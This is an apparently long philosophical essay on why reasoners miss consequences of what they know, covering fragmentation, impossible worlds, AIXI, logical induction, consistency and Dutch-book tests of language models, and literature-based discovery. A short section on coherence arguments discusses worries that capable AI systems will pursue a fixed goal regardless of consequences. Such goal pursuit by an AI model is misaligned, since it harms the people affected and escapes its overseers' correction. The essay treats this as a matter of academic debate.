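Stalnaker needs that appeal because he identifies what a person believes with a set of possible worlds. Every theorem of logic is true in all worlds, so all theorems express the same proposition, and everyone believes it. Stalnaker says that a student who doubts a theorem is ignorant of a fact about language, namely that this string of symbols expresses that proposition.

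Hartry Field, whom Bjerring and Tang cite, doubts that this can account for how people behave. It is impossible to trisect a 60-degree angle with ruler and compass, and no flat map needs more than four colours. Someone who believes the trisection is possible will pick up a compass, while someone who believes some map needs more than four colours will pick up coloured pencils. Field thinks it implausible that their attitudes to sentences explain the difference.

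Stalnaker saw another difficulty. A logic student may know that each axiom of a system expresses a truth and that the rules lead only from truths to truths. It follows that every theorem expresses a truth, so if her knowledge is closed under logical consequence, she knows this of every theorem, however obscure. Stalnaker's solution is fragmentation, since her knowledge of the axioms may be in one fragment and her knowledge of the rules in another.

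Bjerring and Tang grant him both ideas and ask what happens when the premises and the rules are in the same fragment. Each fragment is a set of worlds and therefore closed, so the student immediately knows everything that the rules can derive from the premises. This is far too much, even for a tiny fragment. Suppose a fragment starts with two sentences, "Rome is hot" and "Rome has fountains", and the rule that joining two true sentences with "and" gives a true sentence. Applying the rule to every ordered pair, including a sentence with itself, gives 6 sentences after one round, 38 after two, 1,446 after three and more than two million after four. These sentences are trivial, but with rules for "if" and "not" the fragment would include theorems that very few people could prove.

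A defender of fragmentation could say that people never have the premises and the rules in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang call this extreme fragmentation and object that it also removes ordinary competence at reasoning. If someone believes that Rome is hot, and that Rome has fountains if it is hot, we could no longer expect them to conclude that Rome has fountains.

The defender could instead say that the student knows the rule in general but fails to see that a particular inference is an instance of it. This does happen, for example when a formula is long and hard to parse. But Bjerring and Tang have assumed that she understands the premises, so they ask what else could keep her from recognizing the instance.

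Bjerring and Tang raise the same objection against Elga and Rayo, who can reply that a person has to respect only entailments among sentences she is attending to. Suppose she is attending to S₁, S₂ and "S₁ and S₂", and has the rule for "and" in mind. They ask why she should then miss "S₂ and (S₁ and S₂)", whose parts she is already attending to. The natural answer is that a person can attend to only a few things at a time, and the longer sentence is one more. That seems right to me as psychology, but then a limit on attention, rather than the boundary between fragments, explains why she misses the sentence.

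*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* draws a similar conclusion and offers a rival account. It starts from a machine that Stalnaker imagined. Component A receives one whole number, component B receives another, and each determines whether its number is odd or even. If the numbers are 1571 and 1591, both components register "odd", which implies that the sum is even. But the machine can't act on that fact until an engineer adds a component C that compares the two results.

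The machine also contains the number 1591. It follows from arithmetic that 1591 is not prime, but no component can work that out. Combining information from different components would not help, because one component already has the whole number and lacks only the means to test it. This is a derivation failure, unlike the machine's retrieval failure about the sum. Stalnaker concluded that fragmentation is only one way information can be out of reach.

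The article's ENT-machine takes two formulas and transforms the first by a rule of inference for a fixed time. If it reaches the second, it outputs that the first entails the second. It can get from s₁ to s₂ and from s₂ to s₃, yet run out of time before getting from s₁ to s₃. Ordinary reasoners fail in this way too, whereas a closed fragment containing the two shorter entailments would also contain the longer one. The machine can fail like this without having separate bodies of belief.

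The argument also applies to Lewis's mistake. Suppose one of his fragments contained the beliefs that the street ran east-west and that the railroad was parallel to it. Then it also contained the belief that the railroad did not run north-south, and in some situation Lewis should have acted on that belief. He may never have been disposed to do so, and it is simpler to say that he hadn't done the reasoning.

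The rival account's weakness is that we know how these machines work only because somebody designed them. The article acknowledges that it has no description of how human minds process information, and no general principle that links access to belief. It cites work that might help, including a model by Solaki and colleagues in which some rules of inference take more effort than others. So far, the account identifies the kind of explanation to look for but does not provide one.

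None of this counts much against fragmentation as a description of the stuck crossword solver, who has nothing difficult to derive and needs no further help once somebody mentions the word. Bjerring and Tang's objection is damaging where people have all the premises in mind and still fail to draw the conclusion.

### Impossible worlds

In 1975 Hintikka proposed a way to repair his theory for such cases. If people don't notice every contradiction, some of the "worlds" they fail to rule out may be logically impossible. In Halpern and Pucella's formal version, an impossible world comes with a list of the sentences true in it, and the list need not obey any law of logic.

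We can add such a world to the pharmacy example. In it, Monday is a public holiday, the pharmacy closes on Monday if Monday is a public holiday, and the pharmacy is open on Monday. If the woman has not ruled this world out, C is not true in every world compatible with her information, so she doesn't know C, although she still knows both premises.

Schwarz finds the appeal to impossible worlds unhelpful. He once overlooked a checkmate in two moves, and he asks whether he had in mind a situation where his opponent couldn't move the bishop or one where the move was no threat. Neither describes what went wrong, since he knew about the bishop and could have seen the threat. A defender can reply that impossible worlds are only a way of keeping track of what someone has and hasn't worked out. But then impossible worlds are open to the same objection as awareness sets, because we can describe a person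 who knows exactly the sentences on some list just by letting her consider one impossible world in which exactly those sentences are true.

So the theory needs some limit on which impossible worlds a competent person can fail to rule out. If it excludes every world that violates an obvious one-step inference, each remaining world contains everything that follows from its contents in one step, and therefore in any number of steps. With a complete set of rules, only logically closed worlds remain and the person is omniscient. But if the theory allows a world that violates a one-step inference, she may fail to make that inference, and then she no longer looks competent. This is the same chain argument as the one about Watson's confidence, and Jens Christian Bjerring and Mark Jago have each developed versions of it.

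Jago answers that "obvious" is vague. Someone who knows the axioms and not a distant theorem must have missed some step in between, but on his view there is no definite fact about which one. This reply has some appeal for long proofs, where nobody can say exactly where a person stops understanding. It is less convincing in the pharmacy case, because there is only one step and we know that she missed it.

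Bjerring and Mattias Skipper proposed a different solution in 2019. They require a competent person to be able to reach the obvious consequences of her beliefs by thinking, but not to believe them already. If a conclusion follows from her beliefs in n steps, she can come to believe it after n steps of reasoning. Someone with time for three steps could work out that the pharmacy is closed but might not find a checkmate that takes twelve. She can be competent even if she believes neither before she starts thinking. In 2020 Skipper and Bjerring published a related proposal for degrees of confidence, which Elga and Rayo regard as a serious alternative to their own.

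Counting steps seems the best treatment of derivation failure among the formal repairs, because it connects what people miss to how much work the inference takes. It could also begin to explain why, as Schwarz observed, people combine two or three facts easily and fail with seven or eight. But the length of a proof depends on the method of proof, as the pigeonhole example showed. The model also doesn't explain why the woman never began an inference that would have taken her one step, though it correctly classes her as able to make it.

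### Topics and questions

Other theories keep the possible worlds and add the subject matter of a belief. Peter Hawke, Aybüke Özgün and Francesco Berto argue that the content of a sentence includes both the worlds where it is true and its topic, meaning what it is about. Kubyshkina and Petrolo apply this approach to ignorance. In their model, the topic of a complex sentence combines the topics of its simple parts, and words like "and" and "not" add nothing to it. A person is ignorant of whether φ is true if her information leaves φ open, or if she does not grasp all of φ's topic.

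This explains the William III case, because the longer of the two equivalent sentences, the one that mentions nuclear war, has a topic he didn't grasp. Kubyshkina and Petrolo add that he might well have accepted "either England can avoid nuclear war with France or it can't" if someone had shown it to him, but that he could not have started reasoning about it himself.

The woman grasps holidays, Mondays and pharmacies, so she grasps the topic of the conclusion that the pharmacy is closed. Her information also implies that conclusion, so in a model with topics alone, she knows it. But people often miss connections between ideas they fully understand, and Hawke, Özgün and Berto add fragmentation to their theory to handle these cases.

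Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek model beliefs as relative to questions. They treat a question as a way of dividing the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. "Is 'dreamt' a six-letter English word ending in MT?" divides them into two groups. "Which six-letter English words end in MT?" divides them into many more, one for every possible list of such words. The stuck crossword solver has an answer to the first question but not to the second.

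In Hoek's version, someone who has answered a larger question has also answered the smaller ones it contains, but answering the smaller ones doesn't guarantee an answer to the larger one. Anyone who can list the six-letter words ending in MT can confirm that "dreamt" is one of them, but many people who can confirm it couldn't have produced the list. In Hoek's theory, this difference between checking and figuring out follows from how questions contain one another, whereas in an access table somebody has to enter it row by row.

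The theory would explain too much if we could account for any missed consequence by saying that it answered a question the person hadn't settled. We therefore need independent evidence of which questions the person has considered, and sometimes the task provides it. The woman had learned whether Monday was a holiday and when the pharmacy closes. Planning her errand should have raised a third question, whether the pharmacy would be open when she got there, and her trip suggests that she never asked it.

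### The juror and the train

Saint-Croix (2024) argues in *The Epistemology of Attention* that the theory of knowledge has focused too much on what people believe and too little on what they attend to. Her main example comes from the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which a jury must decide whether a young man committed murder.

An old man who lives downstairs has testified that he heard the boy threaten to kill someone, and a second later heard a body fall. A woman across the street has testified that she saw the killing through the last two cars of a passing elevated train. All twelve jurors heard both witnesses. Juror 8 points out that such a train takes about ten seconds to pass a given point. If the woman saw the stabbing through the last two cars, the train had been roaring past the old man's window for about ten seconds when the body fell, so he could not have heard the shout. Several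 jurors then change their votes.

Saint-Croix thinks this helps answer the old puzzle of what anyone gains by deduction. Even people who never made a mistake in reasoning would miss some consequences of what they know, because they can attend to only a small part of it. Juror 8's argument is informative because it shows the other jurors a connection they had missed. The example also shows that one person can repair another's retrieval failure without a better memory or more evidence.

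In the dialogue, Juror 8 first describes the two pieces of testimony together, and Juror 3 still wants to know what he is getting at. The jurors see the problem only after Juror 8 adds how long the train takes to pass and how loud it is. A screenplay can't tell us how real juries reason, but this is a believable case in which co-activation, or having two items in mind at once, is not enough because the inference needs two more.

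Saint-Croix notes that people can also use attention to avoid a conclusion. Someone making a New Year's resolution may deliberately avoid thinking about how the last few went, because she knows roughly what she would find. This counts as a retrieval failure by the definition used here, since she never connects the relevant information, but she might not welcome a reminder. A model that records only which information is accessible can't distinguish her from someone who forgot.

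Elga and Rayo treat the choice of what to think about like any other choice. Watson should attend to a part of the sentence if doing so has a higher expected utility than accepting or declining the bet at once. But to estimate the value of comparing two pieces of testimony, a juror needs some idea of what the comparison will reveal, and making that estimate also takes time and effort. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this threat of regress, and note that at some point a thinker may have to pick something without weighing it up.

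### Predictions for two facts side by side

Suppose a friend says to the woman before she leaves home, "Monday is a public holiday, and the pharmacy closes on public holidays." She already knew both facts. The theories differ on what should happen next.

| Theory | With both facts in front of her | Failure it represents best |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | She knows the conclusion only if it is in her awareness set | Retrieval or derivation, without telling them apart |
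| Fragmentation | She knows every joint consequence at once, if the facts enter one fragment | Retrieval |
| Representation processing | She draws the conclusion if her mind can do the work in the time available | Retrieval or derivation, depending on the mechanism |
| Impossible worlds | She may still miss the conclusion | Derivation |
| Limited steps | She can reach the conclusion, since it takes one step | Derivation |
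| Topics alone | She knew the conclusion before her friend spoke | None of the three; she would have to lack a concept |
| Questions | She may still have to ask whether the pharmacy will be open | Retrieval |
| Attention | She is likely to see the conclusion, but may need further prompting | Retrieval |

Fragmentation with closed fragments makes the strongest prediction. If two facts are active together in the same fragment, the reasoner also believes everything that follows from them, whether the inference is easy or hard. The limited-steps theory predicts that having the facts active together will help with short inferences and help less with longer ones. These predictions can be tested, and experiments that give people hints about an analogy come close to doing so.

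The table does not include recognition failure. The man who added up his bank statement had both identical payments in front of him and got the total right. The theories can represent his knowledge that the payments were equal, but not his failure to see that this mattered. Elga and Rayo's use of expected utility comes closest, but it measures the value of a line of thought before he pursues it, and he had already done the sum.

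Most of these theories also don't apply to "happy" and "perhaps". Awareness, impossible worlds and limited steps all deal with consequences, and the words' common origin doesn't follow from anything an ordinary speaker knows. Elga and Rayo's tables contain probabilities, so the row for having both words in mind could give a shared root a higher probability than the other rows do. But their rules cover only words like "and", "or" and "not", so a speaker could satisfy all of them and still not suspect a shared root while looking at both words.

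## Idealised agents in AI theory and how far real models fall short

The usual ideal of rationality in AI theory makes no use of these repairs. It is the Bayesian expected-utility maximiser, an agent that spreads probability over the ways the world might be and takes the action with the best average result. If P(w) is the probability of world w, and U(a, w) is the value of taking action a in that world, the agent picks the action for which the sum

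Σ P(w) U(a, w)

over all worlds is greatest. As the digit of pi showed, an agent whose probabilities obey the standard rules is logically omniscient, so it would never have a reason to stop and think.

### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a fuller version of this ideal, called AIXI. It is a mathematical definition of an agent meant to act well in any environment a computer program could produce.

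In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It then considers every program that would have produced its whole history so far, given the actions it took. A program ℓ bits long gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. AIXI chooses the action that leads to the highest total reward up to some future date, averaged over these programs by weight, assuming it will keep choosing the same way.

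The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. According to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), they are attractive because a predictor that uses them does at least as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error.

AIXI knows what every program outputs, so it misses no consequence of a hypothesis. It also has a rule for judging how plausible a connection is, which logical omniscience alone does not provide. Suppose one program derives "happy" and "hapless" from a single old word for luck, and another gives them separate origins. If both fit all the data and the first is shorter, AIXI gives the first more weight.

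No computer can run AIXI. Finding the programs that fit its history would require determining which programs eventually produce an output and which run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case. Hutter also defined a computable version limited to programs up to a chosen length and running time, but the number of programs doubles with each extra bit. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, the length of a dozen letters of ordinary text.

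### Probabilities that change with thought

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two reasons we may be unsure of a computer's output even when we know its program. We may not have seen the input, which perhaps depended on a coin toss, so we have to go and look. Or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and we haven't done the calculation. In that case thinking alone should change our beliefs, but standard probability theory doesn't account for such a change.

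The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950 and suggested weaker rules for limited reasoners. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), Hacking objects that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute that digit to comply with the theory of personal probability, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Hacking's remedy makes what counts as possible depend on what the person has worked out. A set of bets is a sure loss for her only if she would lose in every case she hasn't yet ruled out. She may therefore be unsure of a theorem until she has proved it.

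For example, before trying any division, she might give 8,633, which equals 89 × 97, a probability of 0.11 of being prime, because 110 of the 1,000 numbers from 8,000 to 8,999 are prime. She then divides it by each of the first twenty-three primes, and none goes in exactly. Only 112 numbers in that range pass all those tests, and 110 of them are prime, so her probability should now be about 0.98. Then she tries 89, which goes in exactly, and her probability falls to 0. Her probability has changed twice without her observing anything new about the world.

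In this example we could read the probabilities off a table of primes. Hacking's rule doesn't cover the case where she has no such table and only suspects that one sentence implies another.

### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* gives a partial answer. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probability for a mathematical sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A probability of 0.5 means the reasoner will buy or sell the share at 50 cents.

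The market opens once a day while a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The traders are computer programs that read the prices and place orders. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10. Every 50-cent share it buys after that is certain to be worth $1. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

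This is weaker than the traditional ban on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, like those Carol's probabilities allowed. Only an omniscient reasoner is safe from every Dutch book.

Traders can also profit from a connection between two sentences when neither sentence is ever settled. Suppose the process proves "A or B" but never proves either one separately. A trader who buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents pays $5 for shares that are together worth at least $10.

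Garrabrant and colleagues construct a market to prove that the criterion can be met. Their algorithm lists every efficiently computable trader by pairing each program with each possible time limit and ignoring any program that overruns. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could overspend it. It then merges the traders into a single trading firm, giving less weight to those further down the list. If any one trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.

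The algorithm then sets prices to keep the firm from profiting. A share's price should go up if the firm would buy at that price and down if it would sell. As long as the firm's orders vary smoothly with prices, a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that some set of prices needs no adjustment. At those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The daily gains add up to less than $1 over all time, so neither the firm nor any trader in it exploits the market.

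The market might, for example, price a list of sentences that each claim that some very distant digit of pi is a 7. If it kept pricing them at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share in each one. About a tenth of the claims should be true, so the trader would pay out 10 cents a share on average and keep 5. By keeping its stakes small and waiting for earlier digits to be computed before betting again, it could make unlimited gains on a limited budget. If the price stayed at 5 cents, it could profit by buying instead. Only prices near 10 cents leave it nothing to gain, provided that no efficient rule picks out the sevens. Each price then stays near 10 cents until the digit has been computed, when it moves to $1 or $0.

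Similar arguments show that every price eventually settles, and that the settled prices are coherent, with probability 1 for every theorem. The market also learns some patterns long before anyone can prove the individual cases. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The claim that it does so for a particular input is easy to write down but may take ages to check. Even so, the market's price on day n for the nth such claim approaches $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start trusting the rest.

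These results concern the long run, and the bounds on how long convergence takes are poor. Changing a market's prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether it meets the criterion, so its beliefs could be nonsense for the first million days. Nothing guarantees a price of 0.1 for any particular digit. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and note that it does not select what to reason about.

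That last limitation matters most for missed connections. The algorithm doesn't have to choose which two sentences to consider together, because for each pair its list already contains a trader that compares the two. This is exhaustive search, which is infeasible for a bounded reasoner, as the counts of word pairs and triples showed.

### Betting against language models

A tester can play the trader's part against a language model by asking it related questions and looking for inconsistent answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this as a way to find mistakes when nobody knows the right answer. In their tests, a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4's forecasts of a sports record went up and down over time, though a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after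 the testers added a felony to his criminal record.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how inconsistent language models' forecasts are. They took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, used a language model to build sets of logically related questions from them, and put each question to the forecaster separately. Ten checks covered rules such as the requirement that the probabilities of P and not-P add up to 1. For each set, they computed the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker that used the forecaster's probabilities.

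For a question and its negation, with probabilities p and q, this profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If the model gives 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1, the result is about 0.01, the lowest value that counted as a failure. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but the result is about 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near certainty.

The researchers ran the test on models of that time, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. Models with more consistent answers tended to forecast better, and the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities. Other checks gave little information about accuracy. The researchers also tried to repair the forecasts with a program called ArbitrageForecaster, which generated related questions and adjusted the model's answers to fit one another. This improved consistency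 on the checks it adjusted for, but not on the other checks, and it did not make the forecasts more accurate.

Researchers disagree about whether the size of an inconsistency matters. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes tests of whether a model gives an event the same probability under different descriptions, rates a broad event at least as likely as a narrower one it includes, and gives an event and its complement probabilities that add up to 1. It records only whether a violation occurs, on the grounds that a bettor could raise the stakes to make any violation as costly as he liked. Paleka and colleagues had already argued that a forecaster who gives a candidate a 48 per cent chance on one run and 50 per cent on the next isn't worthless. Their graded measure seems more useful here, since every bounded reasoner would fail a sufficiently thorough pass-or-fail test.

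### Fourteen questions, separately and together

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 60 days of returns for a stock, measured in standard deviations, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Four basic ranges can be combined into fourteen events that are neither impossible nor certain. In the main test, they asked about each event in a separate session.

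In one of the worst cases, a model gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who bought a third of a unit of each narrow range and sold a third of a unit of the wide one would make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock did.

Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest such guaranteed profit over all fourteen answers at once. It equals the smallest change that would make the answers coherent, measured by the largest shift in any one probability. It averaged 0.0021 (about 0.2 percentage points) for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 0.1994 (about 20 percentage points) for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy differed much less, with error scores from 0.197 to 0.216, though more coherent models were generally more accurate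 (rank correlation 0.91).

They then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. When they asked about all fourteen events in one session, the incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its complement also helped. But pairing events that were more loosely related logically made the answers less coherent, so the benefit doesn't come merely from asking more questions at a time.

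Irrelevant remarks could raise incoherence by as much as a factor of ten. It rose when the person asking mentioned that they had had coffee or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence, because 95 per cent of its answers were identical across five repetitions.

The effect of asking all the questions together suggests that the model's problem was retrieval. It could produce coherent answers, but when it answered one question it didn't work out what it would say about the others. Elga and Rayo's access tables describe this well if we treat each session as a separate row. The people who judged Linda did worse in this respect, since many of them made their mistake even with both statements on the same list.

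This result may not generalise to harder problems. Once a model has chosen probabilities for four ranges, it can get the other ten by addition. Andrews and Sarkar ran these variations on only one model, which they had picked because it seemed especially coherent in early trials. Incoherence rose when they added questions about two stocks or several days, where the probabilities are related in more complicated ways.

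Even if a model's answers are consistent when checked a few at a time, they may not all fit together. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points this out about its own checks, which cover pairs of statements. Suppose a model is certain that exactly one of Ann and Bob will come to dinner, exactly one of Bob and Carol, and exactly one of Ann and Carol. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't.

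It is also unclear which of a model's answers should agree. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends testing a model within one assigned role, such as a weather forecaster, because we may have no reason to expect agreement between roles. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) is stricter about separate conversations, because a bettor could place one bet in each and still be sure of winning. The loss to someone relying on inconsistent answers is the same whether the inconsistency comes from the model's underlying beliefs or, as the paper says it may, from the way testers obtain the answers.

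### Changing one fact and what follows from it

Another way to test closure is to change one of a model's beliefs and see whether the consequences change too. From 2022, researchers developed methods for editing a single fact in a model's weights, for example so that it says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edited model should then also say that the tower is in Italy.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Roi Cohen and colleagues, tested this with about 5,000 edits. If an edit gives someone a new father, for instance, that man's other children should become the person's siblings. The editing methods often changed the stated fact without changing such consequences. Writing the new fact into the prompt worked better than the methods that altered the weights. The study is now dated and concerns edited models rather than ordinary ones, but the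 comparison fits the results on forecasts, because a fact in the prompt is in context when the model answers the related question.

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024) describes a method that aims to teach a model the consequences of a statement during training. The model is given a seed statement, such as the false claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom. It generates statements that the seed implies, such as that the UK is famous for country music, and statements that contradict it. The method then selects statements that are both probable and compatible with one another, and trains the model on them.

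The definition of closure behind this method is narrower than the logical one. It requires that if a model gives P a high probability, and P implies Q, it also gives Q a high probability. But the woman with the prescription needed two premises to conclude that the pharmacy was closed. A model could give each premise a probability of 0.9 and their conjunction only 0.8. If "high" means at least 0.85, the definition doesn't require the model to give the conclusion a high probability. The method can also spread only the consequences that the model generates. It moves the search for connections from answering to training, where there is more time for it, but somebody or something still has to choose the seeds.

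Recent proposals would train models directly to be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding a model for a whole set of related answers and penalising it by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) makes limited Dutch books a training objective. ArbitrageForecaster's failure on checks it had not adjusted for is a reason to test such training on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

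### Whether capable systems will become coherent

Some writers on AI risk argue that highly capable systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers, even if today's models do not. Stephen Omohundro gave an influential version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). On this view, an agent with incoherent preferences wastes resources by its own standards. For example, an agent that pays $1 to swap A for B, $1 to swap B for C and $1 to swap C for A ends up where it started, but $3 poorer. The agent, its designers or its competitors have reasons to remove such errors, so a sufficiently advanced agent will act as if it were maximising the expected value of something. Many worries about AI systems that pursue a fixed goal regardless of the consequences draw on this conclusion.

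Anyone can spot the loop by comparing three swaps, so the first step doesn't require logical omniscience. Taken literally, the conclusion does, because an expected-utility maximiser has coherent probabilities for everything, including the factors of very large numbers. Pressure to avoid losses can't make a system logically omniscient. A system that can't factor a 400-digit number loses nothing to rivals who can't factor it either. Someone who made the number by multiplying two primes could win bets against the system, but the system has no practical way to correct that weakness.

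So the argument supports at most a weaker conclusion, that capable systems won't have errors that they or others can find and exploit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of the argument, makes roughly this claim when he argues that heavily optimised agents will look coherent to humans, because a person who could see an incoherence would have found a way for the agent to do better. "Logical Induction" supports this version by proving that an algorithm can resist exploitation by every efficient trader without being omniscient. But such an algorithm becomes fully coherent only in the limit, so resisting exploitation doesn't show that a system is coherent at any given time.

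Other objections concern preferences rather than logic. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that we can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a function that values twitching most. Coherence alone therefore doesn't imply that a system pursues goals in the worrying sense. Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can avoid sure losses without having a utility function. It may have no settled preference between two options, as long as it never accepts something worse than an option it has already turned down. Katja Grace defended a moderate version of the coherence arguments in 2021. She replied to Shah that they describe a force that pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they don't guarantee that agents get there.

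The measurements give some support to the idea of such a force, since more accurate models tend to be more coherent. But Andrews and Sarkar found a hundredfold difference in coherence among models whose error scores differed by about 10 per cent, so a model can forecast nearly as well as its rivals while contradicting itself far more. No one was placing real bets against these models. If companies began to lose money because their models contradicted themselves, they would have a stronger reason to train the contradictions away, at least for the questions that customers ask. The tests also measure stated probabilities, which are weak evidence of whether a system has stable goals.

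A system that fully met this standard would still miss many connections. A trader can profit from a model's failure to link magnesium and migraine only if the trader has noticed the link. Competition can therefore remove mistakes that somebody already knows how to exploit, but it puts much less pressure on a system to find connections that nobody has made.

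## Cases of connections that went unseen: word origins and medical literature

We have to look at cases to find out how long people overlook real connections and what finally makes them notice. The first case is Alexander's four words.

### The "hap" family

English once had a common noun "hap", meaning luck or chance. Merriam-Webster traces it to the Old Norse "happ", good luck, and dates its first known use in English to the 13th century. "Happen", "hapless", "perhaps" and "happy" all grew out of it, as did "mishap" and "haphazard". Things that happened came about by chance, and a hapless person had no luck. "Perhaps" joins "hap" to the Latin prefix "per" and meant "by chance". According to World Wide Words, a website on the history of English, "happy" first described people with good fortune, and its present meaning developed in the 16th century.

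Alexander had the etymology right, but his example is only partly a retrieval failure. "Hap" has almost disappeared from the language, and "happy" no longer means lucky. A speaker who thinks of "happy" and "perhaps" together sees three shared letters that their present meanings don't explain, and she may never have come across "hap," the word that connects them.

Even someone who has just learned the word "hap" can miss its link to "perhaps". The Saturday Evening Post's *In a Word* (2020), a column on etymology, explains "hap", begins a sentence soon afterwards with "Perhaps", and then asks whether readers caught the joke. The columnist evidently expected some to miss it, but only laboratory work on how readers break words into parts could show how many do.

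Other word families are just as easy to overlook. "Salad", "sauce" and "sausage" all go back to the Latin word for salt. "Disaster" and "asterisk" both contain the Greek word for star, because a disaster was thought to happen under a bad star and "asterisk" means "little star". "Shirt" and "skirt" come from the same Germanic word, which reached modern English as "shirt" through Old English and as "skirt" through Old Norse.

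### Words that only look related

Noticing a resemblance can also mislead people. "Isle" comes from the Latin "insula" by way of French, but "island" comes from an Old English word that had no "s". Around the 15th and 16th centuries, writers began to add the "s" because they thought the word was related to "isle", which made the two words look more alike.

English "have" and Latin "habere" look alike and mean the same thing, but linguists don't think they are related. English words that begin with "h" usually match Latin words that begin with a "k" sound, as "horn" matches "cornu" and "hundred" matches "centum". The accepted Latin relative of "have" is therefore "capere", which means "to seize".

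The same kind of test can connect words that don't look alike. Merriam-Webster lists the Old Church Slavonic "kobĭ", meaning lot or fate, as a relative of "happ". The "h" matches "k", as in English "horn" and Latin "cornu", and the "p" matches "b", as in English "apple" and Russian "yabloko".

Specialists don't always agree on which words share an origin. Dictionaries commonly give a separate origin to another English "hap", meaning to cover or wrap up, but the University of Texas' *Indo-European Lexicon* lists it with "hapless" and "happy".

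A speaker who notices that "happy" and "perhaps" share the letters "hap" has found only a plausible connection between the words. If a speaker notices the shared letters late or never, the main reason is a retrieval failure.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Don Swanson, who worked at the University of Chicago, deliberately looked for missed connections. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* points out that he was a mathematician and information scientist rather than a physician. He was interested in what he called undiscovered public knowledge, meaning conclusions that nobody has drawn even though the supporting facts are already in print.

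His first example, from 1986, concerned Raynaud's disease, in which the blood supply to the fingers or toes shuts down in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, a later paper about software for this kind of search, he found a few reports that Raynaud's patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then looked through articles on these properties whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. He concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that he searched by hand, working from titles.

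Swanson called the substance A, the disease C, and whatever linked them B. One group of articles connects A with B, another connects B with C, and nobody has published the connection between A and C. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, reviewed seven examples from the first ten years of this work. Three of them show how the links ran:

| A | What the first literature reported | What the second literature reported | C |
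|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil | It reduces the thickness of blood | Some patients have abnormally thick blood | Raynaud's disease |
| Magnesium deficiency | Magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a slow wave of silenced activity across the brain's surface | Spreading depression may play a part in attacks | Migraine |
| Arginine, an amino acid | An infusion of it releases growth hormone | Growth hormone raises the level in the blood | Somatomedin C, a hormone |

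As evidence that the two literatures had developed separately, Swanson and Smalheiser also checked that neither cited the other and that later authors had seldom or never cited the two together. Swanson compared 25 articles on fish oil's effects on blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients, and found no citations or other bibliographic clues connecting the two groups.

Someone may still have thought of the idea and not published it. Swanson and Smalheiser accept that they can't rule this out, and say they study the printed record, not what anyone had in mind. That distinction affects how we classify the failure. A rheumatologist who had never read about fish oil had only one of the pieces, so hers was not a retrieval failure. The medical profession as a whole had both pieces in its libraries and never brought them together. Davies (1989) makes the same point in *The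 Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, which says that nobody draws inferences from published information unless somebody retrieves it.

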